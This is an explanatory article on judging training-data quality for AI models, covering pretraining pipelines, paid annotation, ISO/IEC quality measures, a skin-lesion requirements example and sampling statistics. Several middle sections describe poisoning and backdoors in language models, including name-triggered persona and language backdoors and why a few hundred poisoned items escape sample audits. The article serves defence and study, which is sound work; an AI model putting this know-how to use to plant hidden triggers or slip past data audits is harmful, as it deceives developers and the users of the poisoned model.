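# Judging and Protecting the Quality of AI Training Data

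## Training data and the ways they can be bad

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a language model, they are mostly text, such as web pages, scientific papers, computer code, and questions with written answers. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. The model gets most of its knowledge from repeating this over trillions of words. Engineers don't write that knowledge in by hand, so a mistake in the examples can become a mistake in the model, and anyone who can alter the examples can alter the model.

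Developers call that first and largest stage pretraining, and usually do it on text or images gathered mainly from the web. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it answers a question or refuses. The data for the two stages comes from different sources, so it helps to follow one item from each: a web page, and a question-and-answer pair that a developer has bought.

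### From a web page to a model

Suppose a gardener publishes a web page on pruning apple trees. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 language models, so anyone can trace the route such a page takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts at each step.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies much of the public web, first fetches the page and stores it. The Olmo developers used 104 of the organisation's crawls, up to the end of 2024. A text-extraction program then strips out the page's code and keeps the gardener's words. Next, fairly crude filters drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are very short or very long, pages full of symbols or one repeated phrase, and pages in which a language classifier finds no English. These filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

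Most of what remained was copies. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents. A second pass removed near-duplicates, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and left 9.8 billion. A third pass cut repeated passages from within documents, about 14% of the text. The developers kept the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of near-duplicates, so if other sites have republished the pruning advice, the surviving version may come from a site the gardener has never heard of. Duplication on this scale is normal for the web. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a collection drawn from twelve years of crawls, removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

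One classifier then sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics, and another scores each page for quality. The quality classifier was trained to distinguish chatbot conversations and written explanations from ordinary web text, so a high score means only that a page resembles those conversations and explanations. Nobody has checked whether the pruning advice is right.

Mixing sets the share of each kind of text in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The mixture they chose has a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. They also repeated the highest-scoring pages. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times, so the gardener's page could be left out or repeated seven times. The finished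 mix, about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is used for pretraining. A shorter stage follows on 100 billion more selected tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Then comes a stage on long documents, followed by fine-tuning.

The steps are fairly standard. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for web data up to October 2025, plus language models that pick out leftover advertisements and navigation bars. But not every developer carries out all of them. For the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers combined existing public datasets, relied on the filtering already done for those datasets, and ran no deduplication of their own, so a page that is in two of the datasets can appear twice in the training data.

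### From a hired writer to a model

Paid workers write the question-and-answer pairs. Annotation means the labels, ratings or written answers that people or models add to raw data, and a sizeable trade now supplies them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to AI and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. Hundreds of people on her project were inventing questions that a chatbot's users might ask. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made an answer ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not tell Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project halted two days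 after she began.

Recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some developers employ annotators directly. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), made for a Polish language model, used more than 50 annotators on employment contracts. Newcomers were trained for four weeks, and experienced colleagues reviewed what they wrote. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of model answers in 47 languages, used an outside vendor but compared the vendor's annotations with reference labels from experts.

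Once the supplier delivers the pair, it goes into a fine-tuning set, and training pushes the model towards the written answer. The checklist can later be used to grade the model's own answers. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining collections, so one bad pair makes up a much larger share of its dataset than one bad web page does.

### Quality for a purpose

Whether either item is good depends on what the developer wants it for. *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC 5259-1), defines data quality as the characteristic "that the data meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". Those requirements have to follow from the data's purpose.

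The same data can be good for one use and bad for another. Olmo 3's English-only filter removes clutter for an English chatbot, but it would throw out most of the useful text for a model meant to serve Polish speakers. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text comes from a copy that ends in March 2023, which is recent enough to teach the causes of the First World War but too old to teach who holds a given office today. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), calls this idea fitness for purpose, and adds that errors will occur anyway and that quality above the target costs extra money. To apply the idea, organisations split quality into characteristics, such as accuracy or representativeness, and define measures for each.

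Because this definition leaves the requirements to the organisation, data can count as good while failing a test that nobody thought to require. For example, if a developer never required data to come from a known source, data from an unknown source would not count as a quality problem.

The ISO/IEC standard uses "provenance" to mean information about a dataset's source. This can be information on where and when the dataset originated or how someone derived or generated it, proof that it is authentic, or a record of its past and present owners. A list of owners would therefore qualify even if it didn't include what each owner did to the files. Anyone who has to rely on the data needs a fuller record of where they came from, who has held them and what each holder did to them.

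### Three kinds of trouble

Japan AISI lists fifteen typical data problems, with poisoned data between data from unknown sources and sensor spikes. Its list of causes also puts deliberate tampering beside human error and software bugs. This is reasonable for a checklist but less helpful for deciding what to check, because accidental defects, loss of integrity and poisoning call for different checks.

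An honest defect is an error that nobody intended. For example, an annotator marks a wrong answer as right, a language filter leaves a gap, a page is included twice, or a copy of an encyclopedia goes out of date. Reading, counting and comparing will reveal many of these errors because nobody is trying to hide them.

Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation since a known point. Say a reviewer approves a file of question-and-answer pairs on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague tidying a storage folder overwrites it with an earlier draft. Every pair in the draft may be decent, but the reviewer's approval doesn't apply to it. An intruder could make the same swap on purpose. Integrity does not imply quality, since a file that was bad on Monday still has integrity if nobody has changed it.

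Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), cites an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspected malware. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a sharing platform so that the service would misclassify that family. Because they submitted the samples as ordinary contributions, they did not need to break into anything or swap an approved file.

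It is hard to say how common poisoning is. NIST considers it difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, and it lists few real cases: VirusTotal, Gmail's spam filter, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day of its release in 2016. All three systems kept learning from whatever users sent in. But NIST also accepts that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

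### Accurate, fluent and poisoned

A poisoned example doesn't have to contain an error. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels, which someone else assigns in the usual way. An auditor who rechecks the labels may therefore find them all correct.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger case, in which adding clean examples strengthened the effect of poisoned ones. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on requests to name a bird. In the poisoned examples, the user is called Michael and the answer is a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* of 1838 that has since gone out of use. In the clean examples, the user has another name and the answer is a name from the same book that is still current. All the answers are genuine bird names and on topic.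 The researchers then asked the models general questions unrelated to birds. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the replies to Michael took on a 19th-century persona. With 20,000 clean examples added, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, while other names rarely produced the effect.

Plain lists of numbers also worked. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists, none containing a German word. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. When trained on those lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

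Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, little in the data links the odd trait to the name rather than to the task. Once thousands of similar examples lack both the name and the trait, the name predicts the trait better than the task does. Nobody could have caught this by reading a single list of numbers, and a trial run on the suspect file alone would have shown no problem.

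These models were small, and the number lists work only when the model that writes them and the model that learns from them share a starting point, though the bird names don't have that limitation. The experiments therefore don't show how often such data could have a similar effect in a large commercial training run. They do show that a dataset can be unsafe even when each example in it is accurate, fluent and relevant. Reviewers can test quality by comparing the content with the requirements, but to test trustworthiness they have to find out who had the chance to alter the data and how a model behaves after training on the whole set.

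### What poisoning is meant to achieve

An attacker's aim largely determines whether ordinary testing will expose the attack. The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls untargeted poisoning. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote "spam" emails full of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a spam filter that learned from them began to block legitimate messages. Standard accuracy figures usually reveal this sort of damage because it lowers them.

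Targeted poisoning changes one belief, one answer or the model's behavior on a narrow set of inputs, and leaves the rest alone. The VirusTotal incident is an example. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines attacks on language models in which the answers to one task contain a name or sentence chosen by the attacker. A tester who never tries that task will probably not notice the attack.

A backdoor is a behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. NIST dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a category they had chosen. The classifier then assigned new images with the patch to that category. In the bird experiment the trigger was the name Michael. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so the usual evaluations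 can miss a backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns.

Sources classify these attacks differently. *Securing AI Systems* treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, whereas NIST lists them separately. If the planted sentence appears only in summaries, the request for a summary could equally be called a backdoor trigger. The term "integrity attack" is more confusing. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies it to backdoors and other planted behaviours, using "integrity" to refer to the model's behaviour, not to whether a file has changed since approval.

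### Who does the work

ISO/IEC calls the party that created the data the data originator. The gardener and Katya are both originators, and Katya is also the annotator. A data holder has the legal control to let others process the data, and a data user processes the data with that permission. The data usually reaches the developer through a supplier, which is Common Crawl for the web page and Mercor for the question-and-answer pair. The related standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls the supplier an "AI data provider" and the developer an "AI producer", according to the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025). The developer selects, filters and mixes the data and trains the model. An auditor audits the organisations that produce, provide or use AI systems, according to another consultancy, URM Consulting.

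One organisation can fill several of these roles, but hardly anyone sees the whole path. The gardener has no idea that a model will use the page. Katya did not know the buyer, who may never learn her name. Developers who take over a public dataset, as those of *OPEN-1B* did, were not there when other people filtered it. An attacker can exploit that distance because outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and adversaries could infiltrate them. An annotator can tell whether an answer is correct, and a supplier can tell who wrote it, but neither can judge whether the data suit a model whose purpose they do not know. The developer knows that purpose, and so has to write the requirements.

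## Setting quality requirements for a stated purpose

A data requirement is testable if two people who check the same data against it would reach the same answer. "In at least 98% of the images, two dermatologists agree that the whole lesion is visible and in focus" is testable because people can count the images that qualify, whereas "The images should be clear and diverse" depends too much on personal judgment. Developers should write their requirements before they collect any data, because afterward it is tempting to set each threshold just below whatever the data achieve.

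Suppose a hospital group wants a model to triage photographs of skin lesions. Family doctors take the photographs on their phones, and the model sorts them into those a dermatologist should see within days and those that can wait.

### From an intended use to a requirement

Japan AISI places setting quality requirements in a planning stage, before the team acquires any data. The team first gathers users' needs and defines the service's objective, constraints and risks. It then lists the data the service needs, writes a specification for each item and sets the required level of quality.

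ISO/IEC 5259-2, the part of the data quality series on measures, has terms for setting these requirements. The data usage scope describes how and where a developer can use the data in a task, and how the data fit into the AI system. The target population is the population about which the project will draw inferences. A data quality requirement combines a property of the data with acceptance criteria that relate to the usage scope. These criteria may be numbers or judgements.

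The hospital's usage scope might be "phone photographs, taken by family doctors, of lesions on adults in this region, to train a model whose ranking a dermatologist reviews". Most of those words exclude something. "Phone photographs" rules out pictures taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that specialists use. "Taken by family doctors" limits the target population to people who visit a general practice with a worrying mole, most of whom have nothing serious, and excludes patients at a skin-cancer clinic, who have cancer far more often.

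In *Metric Hub*, a library of quality measures for medical data, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) argue against judging data by how well the trained model performs. Many teams do this instead of setting quality requirements. But a model's score also depends on its design and training settings, and a high score means little if the test images don't resemble those the model will be used on. Adding rare cases can lower the average score while making the model more useful in a clinic. A team without written requirements would probably conclude from the lower score that the data had got worse.

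### The ISO/IEC quality model

ISO/IEC uses "data quality model" to mean a defined set of quality characteristics. ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists 23 characteristics in four groups. An organisation selects the ones it needs for its purpose, and may extend or modify the model.

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent (properties of the data themselves) | accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
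| Inherent and system-dependent | accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| System-dependent (properties of the system that holds the data) | availability, portability, recoverability |
| Additional, for analytics and machine learning | auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

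The first three groups come from ISO/IEC 25012, an older and more general standard. It also lists confidentiality, which 5259-2 leaves out and Japan AISI keeps. A hospital's billing records could score well on every characteristic in those groups and still be poor training data. Several of the nine additions, including balance and diversity, apply only to a dataset as a whole.

ISO/IEC sells the full text of its standard, but Japan AISI's open guidebook describes the same characteristics, with points to check and examples of failure for each. Other public catalogues list metrics. The European standards body ETSI has published 18 with their formulas, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security maps ten criteria to 143 metrics and methods, as heise's *Data quality* reports. Metric Hub has 60 metrics,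 but Becker and colleagues consider computing them all neither efficient nor informative. Their decision trees lead from the type of data and the task to a few suitable measures, and they urge teams to record why they chose each measure and what threshold they set.

### Seven characteristics in detail

Most ISO/IEC measures have the same form, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*:

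X = A / B

In the ratio X = A/B, B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and A is the number of those that meet it. If 970 of 1,000 labels are right, X is 0.97. Deciding what counts towards A is the difficult part, and the standard often leaves that open.

**Accuracy** has two main versions. A value is syntactically accurate if it is one of the permitted values, and semantically accurate if it is true. The label "melanoma" on a harmless mole is syntactically accurate but semantically inaccurate. In one test, Jung and colleagues replaced half the values in the text columns of a table about hospitals with other values from the same column. On a scale from 0 to 1, the syntactic score fell by 0.004, while the semantic score, based on a language model's judgment of each value, fell by 0.567. A requirement for "98% accuracy" therefore has to specify which version it means and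 what evidence, such as a biopsy, will be used to check each value.

**Completeness** is the share of required values that are present. The result depends heavily on whether one counts single values, labels or whole records. If each of ten fields is independently missing in 5% of records, 95% of the values are present but only about 60% of the records are complete.

**Representativeness** is the match between the dataset and the target population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out that the word raises further questions: which population, which of its attributes matter, and how to measure the match. Jung and colleagues class the standard's representativeness ratio among the measures that need expert judgement and that no program can automate. Once experts have chosen the attributes, though, a program can compare the shares. *DatasetAgent* (2025), which describes a system for assembling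 image datasets, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how much a dataset's makeup differs from that of its target population, where pᵢ is group i's share of the dataset and qᵢ is its share of the population. It is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) reports that HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, has about 20 images of lighter skin for every one of darker skin, and cites a ratio of 22 to 1 for the source population. The divergence between those two ratios is about 0.0002. If the target is instead a region where 70% of patients have lighter skin and 30% darker, the divergence for the same images is about 0.21, roughly a thousand times as much.

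**Balance** means that the groups in a dataset are of similar size. The simplest measure is the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest, so 1 is perfect balance. Japan AISI's guidebook defines balance as representing all relevant categories "proportionally", which readers could easily take to mean in proportion to the population. That would make balance the same as representativeness, but the guidebook warns that the two can differ because real-world data are not always evenly distributed. A written requirement should therefore state the ratio rather than use the word "proportionally".

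**Diversity** is the range of what the dataset includes. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) separates it from balance with the example of clients sorted into age groups: the groups in a dataset can be equal in size even if some ages in the population are missing altogether. For diversity of sources, *DatasetAgent* uses entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Now pᵢ is the share of images from source i. Four clinics that each supply a quarter of the images give 2 bits. If one clinic supplies 97% and the other three 1% each, the figure drops to about 0.24 bits, although there are still four clinics.

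**Relevance** is the share of records, or of recorded features, that suit the intended use. A dermatoscope picture may be sharp and correctly labelled but irrelevant to a model for phone photographs. Irrelevant features can do harm. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside lesions they suspect are cancerous, a model may learn to predict cancer from the presence of a ruler.

**Similarity** concerns records that are too alike. A model learns much less from ten photographs of one mole than from photographs of ten moles. A simple measure is the share of images that repeat a lesion already in the set. A set of 10,000 photographs of 2,500 lesions scores 0.75, and lower is better.

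### Requirements for the skin-lesion dataset

The thresholds below are invented for illustration. They assume eight clinics and the region described above, where 30% of patients have darker skin. A real team would set its own thresholds with dermatologists and statisticians.

| Characteristic | Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of melanoma labels that match a biopsy report; share of harmless labels that match a biopsy or two dermatologists' opinions | 99%; 97% | A melanoma labelled as harmless teaches the model to make a patient wait. Doctors rarely biopsy harmless moles, so those labels need another check. |
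| Completeness | Share of records with a label, age band, skin tone, body site and camera type | 95% of records | Without skin tone, nobody can check representativeness. |
| Representativeness | KL divergence between skin-tone shares in the test set and in the region's patients | At most 0.01 | The test result should predict performance on the region's own patients. This limit lets the darker-skinned share fall from 30% to about 24%. |
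| Balance | Melanoma images divided by harmless images in the training set | At least 0.25 | Melanoma is rare in general practice, and the model needs many examples of it. |
| Diversity | Entropy across the eight clinics; number of melanomas on darker skin in the training set | At least 2.5 bits out of a possible 3; at least 300 | The model could otherwise learn one clinic's lighting, or hardly see melanoma on darker skin. |
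| Relevance | Share of images that are phone photographs taken before treatment | 98% | Doctors will send the model no other sort. |
| Similarity | Share of images that repeat a lesion; number of lesions in both training and test sets | At most 20%; none | A model can recognise a lesion it has seen before, which would inflate the test score. |
| Traceability | Share of images with a record of the clinic, the camera and every later edit | 100% | If one clinic's images turn out to be faulty, the team can find and remove them. |

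Stating the reason for a threshold makes it easier to revise later. If the hospital extends the service to children, the team can see that the representativeness figures no longer apply and that the similarity limit probably still does. Some requirements are also much harder to meet than others. Removing duplicates is easy, but finding 300 melanomas on darker skin may take years or need partners abroad. For high-risk uses, Japan AISI advises particular care with provenance, representativeness, bias, personal data, evaluation of outputs and auditability.

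### Representativeness against balance

The table applies balance to the training images and representativeness to the test images because one set of images can't satisfy both. Suppose 2% of the lesions that family doctors photograph are melanomas, and 5% of those melanomas are on darker skin. A representative set of 10,000 images then contains 200 melanomas, ten of them on darker skin. A model that missed only those ten would still catch 95% of melanomas overall.

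Making half the images melanomas gives the model plenty to learn from but distorts the test results. A model might flag 90% of melanomas and wrongly flag 10% of harmless lesions. On the balanced set, 90% of the lesions it flags would be melanomas. In the doctors' practices, the same model would flag 180 melanomas and 980 harmless lesions in every 10,000 photographs, so only about 16% of the lesions it flags would be melanomas. Dermatologists who had planned their appointments around the balanced-set figure would have far too few.

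The usual solution is to train on a set enriched with rare cases, record how much the team enriched it, and test on a set that mirrors the population. Ten melanomas on darker skin are too few to test with, so the hospital also needs a separate test set for that group. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) calls this coverage, meaning the extent to which the relevant subsets of a dataset are themselves varied and balanced.

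Representative data does not guarantee that a model will perform well for minority groups. The documentation for HAM10000 describes the collection as diverse and representative, citing its size and range of lesion types, and its skin-tone ratio is close to the one cited for its source population. But only about 5% of the images show darker skin, and *Predictive Representativity* warns against treating such a match as a proxy for how well a model will perform. European law requires representative data for high-risk systems, but a developer who met that duty by copying the population's proportions could still build a model that performs poorly for a minority.

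### Accurate text that a developer may want to remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a purpose for which accurate scientific text made the data worse, unlike the earlier examples, where greater accuracy or relevance made it better. The researchers focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of further training usually remove the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The researchers therefore tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the model from the start.

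They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched the data for keywords drawn from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a later stage on selected text. A milder version used a classifier to re-examine the flagged documents in the later stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

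The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice exam about biology related to such threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On a version that hid the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on standard tests of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had resisted.

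The filter offers little protection when a model has a search tool, because the filtered models could still use an answer if a passage in the prompt contained it. The models tested were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the exam measures knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology documents and found no compelling benefit over filtering alone. Retraining on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by teaching them the style of the exam.

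The filtered dataset is therefore better for an open general-purpose model. A developer building an assistant for virologists would rightly call it incomplete, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little and showed only that filtering preserved *unrelated* abilities.

### Toxic text that a developer may want to keep

Developers commonly filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this helps once a model has been through later training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small relative of the Olmo 3 models, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5%. The researchers trained each version twice with different random starting points.

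They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

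| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without steering or supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 4chan data was worse than the model trained on clean data. Under weak steering, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost no added loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but reduced the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. Supervised fine-tuning helped only slightly.

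Li and colleagues think a model trained on a lot of toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other ideas, so developers can suppress it with less harm to the model's other abilities. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did detect toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at about 10% and then shrank.

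The paper calls its answer on whether to filter toxic data "definitive", which is too strong for a study of one forum and one model size. The models with more 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, and forum posts differ from cleaned web pages in more than their toxicity. The researchers more modestly advise developers to find the right share of toxic data by experiment.

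### How far the two studies conflict

O'Brien and colleagues recommend removing unwanted text and Li and colleagues recommend keeping some, but they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew precise facts that occur in a small fraction of documents, while Li and colleagues tested whether a model wrote abusively, which takes no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this explains the difference, because filtering can prevent *knowledge*, but a *propensity* such as toxicity can emerge anyway, and a model may need to have seen examples of it to avoid it. In support, they found that models another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content were no more consistently resistant to retraining than unfiltered ones.

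Openly released models create a conflict because steering happens while a model runs. Anyone who downloads the model can leave steering out, and would then have the version that scores 49.50 instead of 41.40. Li and colleagues did not test whether their other treatments survive retraining. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could reasonably require a minimum share of toxic text in pretraining, but one that publishes the model has more reason to set a maximum.

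## Measuring the quality of a dataset

A requirement such as "97% of labels are correct" is of little use until someone measures the data against it. Programs can check every item in a dataset cheaply, but they find only simple faults. People find subtler faults, but having them check more than a sample is too expensive. Training a model on the data costs the most, but it is the most direct way to measure how the data affect a model, which is what developers care about most. It makes sense to run the least expensive checks first, so that developers don't pay experts to review files that won't open.

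### Automatic checks

The simplest programs check that each file opens, each record has its required fields and each label is one of the permitted values. With web pages, a developer also has to check whether the text-extraction program kept the article and dropped the menus. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text versions of its pages, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that these retained too many menus and too much boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on differently extracted text from the same crawl, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on the ready-made text averaged 20.7 across 22 tasks, while those trained on text from better extraction programs averaged 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the program.

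Language checks use a classifier to score each page, and the developer chooses a cut-off. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token public dataset, keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. A stricter cut-off would shrink the dataset and raise its measured share of English, so a requirement of "99% English" means little unless it also specifies the classifier and the cut-off.

Exact duplicates are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short fingerprint and compare fingerprints. Near-duplicates need a definition of "near". For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues split each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so they used a shortcut called MinHash. A MinHash function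 turns every run into a number and keeps the smallest, and two documents get the same smallest number with probability *s*. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 of these numbers per document, in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The chance of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that share half their runs of text have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. If they share 75%, the chance is 77%, and if they share 90%, it is almost 100%. Other detection settings would give a different duplicate rate for the same data.

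A lower duplicate rate doesn't always mean better data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, working back from the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and the resulting dataset was hardly better to train on than one with all its duplicates. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text they had deleted from it, and the deleted text produced the better model. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls, while junk often appears only once. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked much better.

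Programs can also check for contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data. Li, Fang and colleagues searched for pages containing a question from either of two popular tests together with at least one of its answer options. They deleted the matching text and trained a new model. It scored slightly higher than the original, with 52.7 instead of 51.8 on one test and 78.4 instead of 77.9 on the other, so such contamination had probably not inflated the original results. The search produced many false alarms, and searches for matching wording generally miss paraphrased or translated questions.

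### The error margin of a sample

No program can reliably tell whether the advice on a web page is sound, so people have to read some pages. Suppose inspectors draw 4,000 documents at random and find 160 defective, or 4%. To see how far the true share might be from 4%, score each document 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is not. If the true share is *p*, the variance of one score is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of *n* independent scores is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

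SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Here, 1.96 standard errors is 0.6 percentage points, so the inspectors can report a defect rate of roughly 3.4% to 4.6%.

The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the dataset, so a sample of 4,000 documents is about as informative for a dataset of ten billion as for one of a million. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

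The calculation assumes a random sample. The first 4,000 lines of a file are not random, since they may all come from one website. The calculation also gives a margin only for the dataset as a whole. If 1% of the documents are in Polish, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 40 of them, and a 4% defect rate among 40 documents has a margin of about six points either way. A developer who cares about Polish needs a separate sample of Polish documents.

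Inspectors make mistakes, and a larger sample does not correct for them. If inspectors catch 80% of defective documents and wrongly flag 2% of good ones, a dataset with 4% defective documents will appear to have about 5.1%.

### Rare items

A sample that estimates a common fault well can easily miss a rare one. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, each random draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − p, and *n* draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore:

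P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take 250 bad documents among 100 million. The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor. Then *p* is 0.0000025, and a sample of 4,000 has only a 1% chance of including even one. Setting P to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 1.2 million

Reading about 1.2 million documents to find a single bad one would take 20,000 hours at one minute per document, or more than ten years' work for one person. The reader would also have to recognise the bad document when they reached it.

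The same formula shows what inspectors can conclude from a sample with no defects. If they find none in *n* documents, they can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below about 3/n. For 4,000 documents the limit is 0.075%, which still allows 75,000 bad documents in a dataset of 100 million. Ordinary requirements need smaller samples. A hospital can be 95% confident that at least 99% of its melanoma labels match a biopsy if it checks about 300 at random and all 300 match.

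### China's sampling rules

China has put numbers of this kind into its rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation followed in 2025 with a national standard of the same title, GB/T 45654-2025.

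| | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 (in force since 1 November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each source | Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Same |
| Check by people | At least 4,000 items from all the training data; at least 96% must pass | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text, images, audio or video; at least 96% must pass |
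| Check by keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of all the training data; at least 98% must pass | At least 10% of each type; at least 98% must pass |
| Place of the two checks in the document | Main text, as requirements | An appendix marked "for reference" |

Sampling each type separately is an improvement, because a few bad videos could otherwise go unnoticed among millions of text files. The new standard moves the 4,000-item check to an appendix, which makes it a reference method, but the main text still sets the 5% limit and requires providers to filter all their training data.

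An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy. The list includes gross inaccuracy only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, so a page with a wrong date would normally pass. The pass rate therefore measures compliance with content rules, which is much narrower than quality.

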